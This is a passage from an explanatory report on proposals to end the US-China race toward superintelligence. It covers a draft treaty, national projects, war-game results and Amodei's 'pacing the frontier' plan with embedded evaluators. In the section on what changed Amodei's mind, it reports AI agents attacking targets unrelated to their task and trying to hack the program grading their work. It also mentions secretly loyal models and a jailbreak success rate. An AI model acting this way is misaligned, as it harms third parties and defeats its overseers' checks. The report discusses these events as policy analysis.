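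In that example, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The confidence required is always 100 per cent minus the danger of racing. If officials also counted the risks of war and of a coup, and put the total at 50 per cent, they would need to be only 50 per cent sure that China would hold back. So officials have to believe that the race is very dangerous, not just that the assumptions behind it make it more dangerous.

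Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, wrote that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to one. Trump's talk of "hoaxes" suggests that Washington has not become much more worried since. An official can easily believe, without contradiction, that superintelligence would win wars and that American engineers will keep it under control. That may be mistaken, but an official who believes both will want to race.

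Some of the public, though, already supports a ban. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Scher and colleagues cited the statement when they presented their treaty at a conference in 2026. Changing minds in this way is probably more important to the case for a treaty than anything in the treaty's text.

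### A draft treaty

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement, because they think no sensible government would want to break it while others kept it. Scher and colleagues rely much less on governments being sensible, and one of the fifteen articles in their draft treaty authorises military attacks on data centres.

The United States and China would have to join first. They would be the only founding members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve training and revise the limits day to day. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the coalition and recommend amendments, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members. Scher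 and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change as quickly as the technology.

The main limits concern the amount of computing that developers use to train a model, measured in single arithmetic operations.

| Training run | What states would have to do |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbid it |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report it in advance and get approval from both a US and a Chinese inspector |
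| Less than 10²² | Nothing |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Forbid it |

These are strict limits. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the cap would allow, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already above the cap. People could keep using those models but could not train their successors. A French company planning a medium-sized training run would need an American and a Chinese official to come to its data centre and sign their approval. The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical AI and self-driving cars.

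Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to arrange this. The 16-chip threshold follows from the limits on training. A small private cluster of 16 chips running continuously could pass the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

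Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year as algorithms improve. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained at the cap while using too little computing to be checked. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but the treaty needs these bans because enforcing it without them would eventually require monitoring home computers.

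All this could last for decades. The restrictions would end when the world's leaders were satisfied that the danger had passed. One suggested condition is that researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the long approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments must guess at each other's progress and may guess wrong. A halt would prolong that period, though governments that inspected each other's data centres would have less to guess about.

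Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to sign the whole thing at once. They sketch a possible sequence:

1. The US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments set up secure lines of communication and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
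4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Countries work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. They build it.

Scher and colleagues want training to stop before any AI can automate AI research, because after that governments would have to police what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. If Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 is roughly right, there may not be time to begin with three easier stages.

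### Countries that refuse

Members of the coalition would not sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside it. Scher and colleagues hope that most governments would join to get access to chips, and because the United States and China would both press them to. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway could face sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed, any member could sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat was over, but it would not need the Council's permission first.

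A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would then face the same threats as any other outsider. Scher and colleagues know that this is harsher than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. They think the world can survive a few extra nuclear powers but not a single uncontrolled superintelligence.

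The draft is weaker against its two most powerful members. The Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and, as a last resort, on its willingness to attack the other.

Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspectors might learn secrets that have nothing to do with AI. The United States would give up its technological lead, and governments would acquire powers they could abuse. The treaty might also fail if a member ran a secret project or an outsider got ahead. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable.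 A government that put the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably refuse to sign.

### Separating military from civilian AI

A milder proposal would ask governments to give up much less. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues' collection, think that ordinary arms control does not suit AI because its military and civilian uses are so often identical. To be sure that a country was not building AI weapons, an inspector would have to look deep into its armed forces and economy, which few governments would allow.

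Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. The cartel could require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on separate hardware or follow particular safety rules. Governments might encourage companies to join by paying more for compliant products, helping with the costs of compliance, and shutting other companies out of valuable markets.

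The cartel might make war less likely. If China could see that a new American model was a commercial product, it would have less reason to fear an attack or to attack first. Governments could also join without believing that AI might kill everyone, a considerable advantage over the draft treaty. But the cartel would not end the race. A company could build superintelligence in a civilian data centre with the required watermarks, and Katzke and Futerman's argument would still apply.

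It may also be hard to keep military and civilian AI apart. Miles Brundage, another contributor, doubts that anyone could tell from the outside which kind of work a computer is doing, although he is more hopeful about combining special hardware with checks on the software. Armed forces may also come to depend heavily on private companies' models and might not want to give up that convenience.

Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. They think a treaty on superintelligence could work, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and because no army or economy depends on it yet. Such a treaty would be hard to apply, however, because companies also use the largest data centres to train commercial models, and they hope that one of these models will turn out to be the last step before superintelligence. Scher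 and colleagues avoid this problem by capping all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Their rule would be much easier to apply, but states would have to give up much more.

### Who would gain from a halt

A halt would not affect everyone equally. The best American models are still ahead of the best Chinese ones, and under the draft both countries could keep using their existing models. Neither could train anything better, so the gap might last as long as the treaty. The whole Council would have to consent to transfers of chip-making equipment, so the United States could veto China's purchases of Dutch machines. A Chinese negotiator might well see these terms as a way to make a temporary American lead permanent.

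An American negotiator might reasonably complain that the United States was giving up its chance to get further ahead. But countries with no frontier models would have the strongest complaint. They would have to promise not to train one while the treaty lasted, under rules that two other countries could change without their consent.

Scher and colleagues come closest to answering this in their notes on the Executive Council. They say the United States and China would dominate any agreement on AI, and other powerful countries will join only if it serves their interests, so the countries involved should bargain over who gets a seat. This is probably how treaties come about, but it gives the excluded countries no reason to think the arrangement is fair. A better reason for them to sign is that a superintelligence built in California or Beijing would put them at risk too, and they currently have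 no say in whether one is built either.

A related worry is that officials who can track every large group of chips, approve training runs and question researchers about their work could use these powers at home to suppress dissent or favour their friends. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and nobody might ever be able to remove them. A treaty would at least give societies time to decide who should have that power. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. They also argue that narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries would limit abuse.

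This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't will compare the treaty with ordinary AI regulation, and it will look like an enormous extension of state power to prevent something that may never happen. The proposed safeguards would also work better in some countries than others. American researchers could challenge an abusive order in court, while Chinese researchers would have to hope that foreign inspectors sent to count chips also paid attention to how the government was treating them.

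## The case for one project or a clear lead first

Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave the American and Chinese firms in business, each with data centres to inspect and its own reasons to cheat. Some people would take one of two steps before negotiating. Governments could merge each country's firms into a national project, a single development effort that the government runs or directs, leaving only two parties. Or the United States and its allies could get so far ahead that China would have little to gain by racing, and then offer terms.

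### Two projects instead of a dozen firms

A president who had signed a limit on training could order a national project to obey it, instead of making several companies comply. The project's engineers would also no longer have to guess how far ahead a domestic rival was. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* briefly argues for merging competitors on similar grounds, because a company with few or no rivals is less likely to believe it is in a race.

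AI Impacts, however, favors keeping the supply chain divided. Suppose five companies are each the only supplier of one part: chips, operating systems, training data, base models or fine-tuning. Any of them could slow development if it became worried, because the others would have nobody else to buy from. If a single project owned the whole chain, safety would depend on that project being careful.

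The research organisation Forethought examines the idea in much more detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still race each other and governments could restrain separate firms through regulation. Competition also does some good, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

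The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Epoch AI puts the American lead at about seven months. Suppose the merged project wants a year for safety work before its last step, and pooling the country's chips stretches the lead to twelve months. The project could then take its year and still finish no later than China. But if China merged its own firms in response and gained four months, the American lead would be only eight months, too short for the year of safety work. Forethought mentions other things that might slow the American project, including bureaucracy, a narrower range of ideas and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop, however large its lead.

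Forethought is also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks merging would probably do more to keep models away from terrorists and other less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try. The government could also give several separate firms better protection, or require them to pay for it themselves.

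Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power and make a coup easier. A firm that keeps its best model to itself today risks losing customers to a competitor. A single project would face no such pressure, so the rest of society might have only much weaker AI. The project would probably be closer to the government than any one firm is now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had trained its models to be secretly loyal to a small group.

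The government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power. A treaty might also be harder to enforce against a single national project. American firms have a commercial reason to report a domestic rival they suspect of cheating, but foreign inspectors at a national project would have to rely on one of its own employees to speak up.

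Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it thinks nobody should be confident either way. It puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent would worry more about racing and less about coups. But that would favour merging only if merging reduced racing overall, and Forethought can't tell whether it would. It thinks running either arrangement well matters more than choosing between them.

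Some supporters of a single project say that rising training costs will force developers to merge anyway, so governments should start the merger early and do it properly. Forethought doubts this. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could share the revenue and both make a profit. A government worried about national security could also work through contracts and partnerships without taking over development.

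None of this quite settles whether merging would help negotiations. Forethought counts a Chinese merger as a drawback because it would speed China up, but a plan for two national projects to negotiate with each other requires that merger. The risk is that both countries would merge their projects and become faster, and might then fail to agree.

### Forty-three rehearsals

People have at least acted this out in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Three of the researchers ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, but five at conferences had 20 to 60. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

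The players form four teams, two representing the US and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams are trying to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing that turn, and it can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then decides the results, often by rolling dice. A team that builds radically transformative AI rolls to determine whether it is safe, and if any team's system is unsafe, the game ends badly for everyone.

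Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalisation, especially together with an international agreement, solved the coordination problem best and gave players the greatest chance of winning. But it happened in only a small number of games, and even then deception sometimes destroyed the agreement and led to conflict at the end. When teams had agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not.

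No team in any of the games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them. Many players knew about AI risk, and those playing companies had often spent the game lecturing governments about it. Some groups paused earlier, before anyone had built AGI, and their games frequently went better. This suggests that a pause is easier to agree on before anyone has a system ready to deploy.

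The players may have refused to wait partly because of how the game ends. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting probably meant giving up the win. A real government might be more willing to wait, because it would have to live with the consequences. But a real company would have billions of dollars at stake, whereas the players could only lose a game.

The rules also affected what the facilitators learned about nationalisation. They found that China could take over its companies more easily than the United States could, but they had often required American attempts to pass an extra test representing opposition in Congress or the courts. The Americans usually settled for a public-private partnership, and the company often kept the final decision about deployment. So the games rarely tested negotiations between two fully national projects.

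A game like this can reveal moves that a theorist might miss. It can also show that people who understand a danger may still press ahead once they are playing a competitor. It can't show how likely any of this is in reality, or whether nationalisation caused the better endings. Players inclined to cooperate may have been more willing both to nationalise and to sign agreements. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most sessions took place in Britain and the United States, and many players were less comfortable playing Chinese officials than Western ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

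### Getting ahead before offering terms

The other proposal is to leave the firms separate and widen the gap between countries. Its best-known version is the "entente strategy" that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until even they preferred to stop competing, accept the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

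Amodei does not expect AI to favor democracy by itself. It could give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance, and he finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". He therefore thinks it matters a great deal who is ahead when powerful AI arrives, even if the lead is temporary.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) turns this into a policy for the next two years. Anthropic said American models were at least several months ahead of China's and the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months. With that lead, China would not match an American breakthrough in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic fears that a close race would pressure companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage.

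The plan depends on chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It said that Chinese companies kept up partly by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American ones, which they obtained through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic wanted the US government to stop these practices and promote American AI abroad. These policies would benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back some of its competitors.

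Anthropic also argued that Chinese firms were less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but they are not evidence that American firms could control a superintelligence.

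A lead might make China readier to negotiate, but it would also give the United States less reason to offer an agreement. In the first table of payoffs, two developers get 2 each if both race and 3 each if both hold back. If the United States were so far ahead that it was sure to win, racing would give it 4 and China 0. China would then gain 3 points from an agreement to hold back, while the United States would lose 1. Washington would still gain from an agreement if it thought the shared danger was serious enough to make mutual restraint worth 5. But China would have a reason to cheat during a pause, because it could use the time to catch up.

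Amodei's bargain avoids part of this problem by being unequal. The race would end because China would stop competing, while the democracies would keep their lead and share some of the benefits. Even a poor deal might be better for China than losing, but Chinese leaders would have to believe that the democracies would keep their promises once China had no way to punish them for breaking them.

They might also dislike what came afterwards. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top, and imagines giving dissidents AI tools that dictators cannot block. After years of watching the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded almost the opposite about what an agreement needs. They found that good outcomes often required each side to promise that the other's system of government could survive. They live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values,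 but they had become more willing to accept a Chinese victory if the West kept its autonomy. Amodei could offer Beijing a similar promise, but only by giving up part of what he hopes the lead will achieve.

### Whether seeking a lead is itself the race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the entente would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that "scaling quickly" means racing to AGI. If the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control AGI, both sides lose when either one builds it.

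If Tegmark is right, the 4 for winning alone in the first table should be a 0, and so should the 2 for racing together. Holding back is then never worse than racing, and it is better if the rival holds back too. Neither country has to trust the other, which is why Tegmark begins with national safety standards rather than a treaty. He wants each government to set them in its own interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and to allow any AI that people can control. Developers of AGI would have to estimate the risk of losing control as a number and show that it was low enough, much as jet engine makers must measure how often their engines fail. The United States and China could harmonise their standards later and press other countries to adopt them.

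Tegmark's argument depends on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. According to him, supporters of the entente agree that a superhuman AI could take over, but expect to keep control of theirs. Someone who thinks they will probably keep control, and who fears a permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI, still has a reason to race. A commenter on Tegmark's essay asked whether there was any reason to think China would hold back if the West did. By Tegmark's logic, China has a reason to hold back, but only if its leaders share his view of the danger.

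Anthropic's paper gives a different answer, without mentioning Tegmark. If the worst danger comes from a close race, a lead should reduce it, because the country in front has time to stop and test. Forethought accepts this reasoning and notes that, paradoxically, speeding up now could allow the United States to slow down later. The United States can also lengthen its lead by denying China chips, without building anything faster. Tegmark's objection is strongest against the "scaling quickly" in Amodei's essay and weaker against export controls, which make up much of Anthropic's plan.

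But China may not wait quietly while the gap widens. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In about a third of the more recent games, the Chinese team moved against Taiwan mainly because it needed computing power, and it seized the chip factories there. These were only games, but they show how tighter chip controls could provoke the conflict that a lead is meant to deter. Katzke and Futerman predicted much the same from theory. Anthropic's favourable scenario, in which the American lead keeps growing, might increase this risk, since China would have less hope of catching up each year and more reason to use sabotage early.

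Other critics question the assumptions about China and America. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as articles of faith. A writer in Current Affairs mocked the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and pointed out that the US government, which would control much of this power, had just invaded another country. Governments outside the coalition would presumably also take note of the invasion.

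It is also unclear when the lead would be large enough. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. Anthropic itself warns that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good. Without one, Washington may never feel safe enough to stop. Anthropic did not say how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, or what it would offer China in return. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress without giving up the American lead, so he no longer thinks the slowdown should wait until the lead is secure.

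## The case for firm agreements backed by governments

Amodei's September essay makes the fullest case that neither firms nor governments can end the race alone. One firm could let inspectors in immediately, but it can't make its rivals do the same. The American firms could slow down together, but competition law may forbid some ways of doing so, and Chinese firms would carry on. Governments can bind every firm on their territory, but they know much less than the firms about what the newest models can do. Amodei therefore wants the firms to act first, democratic governments to help them set common rules, and the United States to seek whatever agreement it can get with China.

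He calls this "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training new models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had no good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Trying to make them safe, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 have these abilities, so researchers can study their faults directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

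He was convinced that this time would not come by itself, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. This was mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being told to. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more skilled swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not show how he arrived at these figures.

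The attack alone would be a reason for better monitoring. It is a reason to slow down only because progress is faster, so a much more capable swarm might appear before anyone fixes what went wrong with this one.

The essay also appeared four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a widely read post. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) put the post's views at 172 million. Amodei was clearly under pressure to respond, but his company had been moving toward this position for months. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described Anthropic as urging its rivals to accept a form of arms control.

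### What each step would do

As a first step, each frontier firm would give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would check whether the firm kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

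Evaluators could make a slowdown easier to agree on by raising *p*, the probability that a firm assigns to its rivals holding back. OpenAI might not believe Anthropic's own account of its safety work, but it might believe an outsider who had spent months inside the company. If only Anthropic lets evaluators in, however, it learns nothing about its rivals in return.

In the second step, frontier firms in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to "unchecked" progress. Amodei wants governments involved partly because some of this coordination would be legally difficult without them. Governments can also punish a firm that breaks the agreement, which other firms have no comparable way to do.

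Amodei argues that American firms should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slow more, he says, Chinese projects will pull ahead, take the risks that American firms were avoiding, and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies militarily. This argument appears in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, a hostile commentary. To protect the lead, Amodei proposes denying China AI chips and chipmaking equipment, tightening security at American firms, and cracking down on unauthorized distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

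This leaves the plan short of time. Amodei wants a year or two, but Epoch AI puts the American lead at about seven months. Anthropic said in its May paper that tighter chip controls could extend the lead to 12–24 months, which would be about enough. The plan therefore needs either very effective controls or a slowdown in China too.

China's cooperation is the third step. Amodei described three agreements that the United States might seek, here in order from easiest to hardest:

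1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users make them.
2. Testing of models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly by a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself.

A ban on AI-made bioweapons would require almost nothing of either government, since neither wants terrorists to have them. But it would hardly help end the race, because both countries could still build superintelligence. Shared testing would require each country to show its models to a body the other helps run. The speed limit would affect the race most, but each government would have to restrain the process it hopes will put it ahead.

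Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works if both sides comply, but if one cheats, its better models help it build even better ones, so its advantage could grow with every generation. Missile silos are also visible from space, whereas a firm could break the speed limit just by using its own model for the wrong kind of research. To rule this out, American inspectors might need employee-like access to DeepSeek, and Chinese inspectors the same access to Anthropic.

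### Who agreed, and to what

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American AI firms endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all agreed by that night, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella was also in favour, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

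Altman went furthest towards a mechanism. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. ABC News reported that he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while this work continued. In November it followed through on at least the first step by naming the four organisations that would work on site.

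Hassabis had already proposed a mechanism in July, a testing organisation, and Google was helping to design the standards body that grew out of such ideas. Musk's support is harder to interpret. His company was not one of the three planning that body, and saying that everyone should slow down does not commit anyone to doing so first. Like Hassabis's answer at Davos, the endorsements are good evidence that these men would accept a common rule, but weak evidence that any of them would slow down without one.

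Their employees had made a more concrete request in the open letter of July, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories did not need to settle who should slow down first. With these tools, a firm could find out whether its rivals had slowed down, and a government could write an enforceable rule.

### Objections from opposite directions

President Trump responded that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei anticipates this objection in his essay. He concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and is easy to dismiss, but argues that the same behaviour in a more capable system could be catastrophic, and that less severe incidents have happened at other firms, including his own. His evidence that the behaviour occurs is reasonably strong, but his evidence on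 how soon a swarm might be able to do catastrophic damage is much weaker. His promise not to give up the lead over China may also be meant for the White House, since it addresses the administration's main reason for wanting speed.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a different accusation in October 2025, that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would suit it and burden its smaller competitors. Some of this suspicion is shared by critics who want much more regulation than Sacks does. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) complains that Amodei asks the government to impose on everyone the practices that Anthropic already follows, and that all his proposals benefit Anthropic.

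Some of Amodei's proposals plainly benefit Anthropic. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. But a rule can be good even if it benefits the firm that proposes it. It matters more whether the rule would bind Anthropic against its wishes, and Amodei's later proposals do better on this than his first ones. He wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's models. He also wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. A firm that wanted lenient regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both state law and lawsuits.

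Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The more serious objection is to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because the government put them there and can impose huge fines. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

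Money makes this worse. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside, many will eventually apply to join them, and may be lenient toward a future employer. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

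Shultz likes the idea of evaluators but objects to Amodei's treatment of China. He thinks Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI, and that such talk antagonises the country whose cooperation matters most. Anthropic does have some evidence, having noted in its May paper how few Chinese labs had published safety test results. But those firms were under the pressure of a race, and their behaviour doesn't show what their government would accept in a negotiation. Amodei's second and third steps also conflict, because the export controls that give American firms time to slow down give Beijing a reason to distrust the offer.

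### The first evaluators

METR was the first to get employee-like access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR would publish its assessment results. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, which partly answers Karpf's objection about money.

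Anthropic hosted six METR employees and gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company kept the right to make them remove sensitive findings from what they published.

It soon used that right. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

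This reason is respectable, but it creates a serious problem for the plan. Evaluators are supposed to reassure rivals so that everyone can slow down, but as long as the race continues, a firm has good grounds for hiding the details that would reassure them. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But they have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows. METR added that much of it was open to several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it.

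A government inspector could see the same evidence without publishing it and could act on it, whereas METR can only tell the public that it is worried. The White House has taken a small step in this direction with its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This goes further than Trump's remarks suggested, but the pledge does not give the evaluators the power of a bank supervisor.

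### From promises to a law

On 30 November Amodei asked for that power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a federal law that would make much of his plan compulsory. Firms would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and every frontier firm would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

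Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Anthropic has reason to care, since the government kept the company's best models off the market for twenty days in June. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that the government should have the power to make these decisions (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). But Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

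The most original part of the outline is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei would let firms keep using AI to write code and filter data, but he wants to prevent models from building their successors, which then build theirs, with no human involvement or understanding. To separate the two, he proposes that a firm wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.

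A waiting period is easier to verify than the safety thresholds in the companies' own frameworks. Whether a model is "safe enough" is a matter of opinion, but an evaluator with access to a firm's records could probably tell whether the firm's researchers had used the new model before day 60. Firms could still argue about which models count as significantly more capable, or release many improvements that are each too small to count.

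In addition to the waiting period, Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather limit how much computing firms use for AI research. He also thinks Amodei is far too optimistic about how long it would take to make the risk very small. Lifland expects it to take many years, much longer than any American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and to resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

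The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei on liability and on letting states go further. He is more doubtful about the "race to the top", Amodei's theory of how good practices spread without a law. According to Amodei, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take an interest in these practices. Amodei says this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as one on safety, and that the safety standards it has reached so far are not good enough to justify the capabilities race.

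All this was still an outline when Amodei published it. He also backed three bills on chip security and related controls, which are meant to restrain China and would not slow any American firm.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

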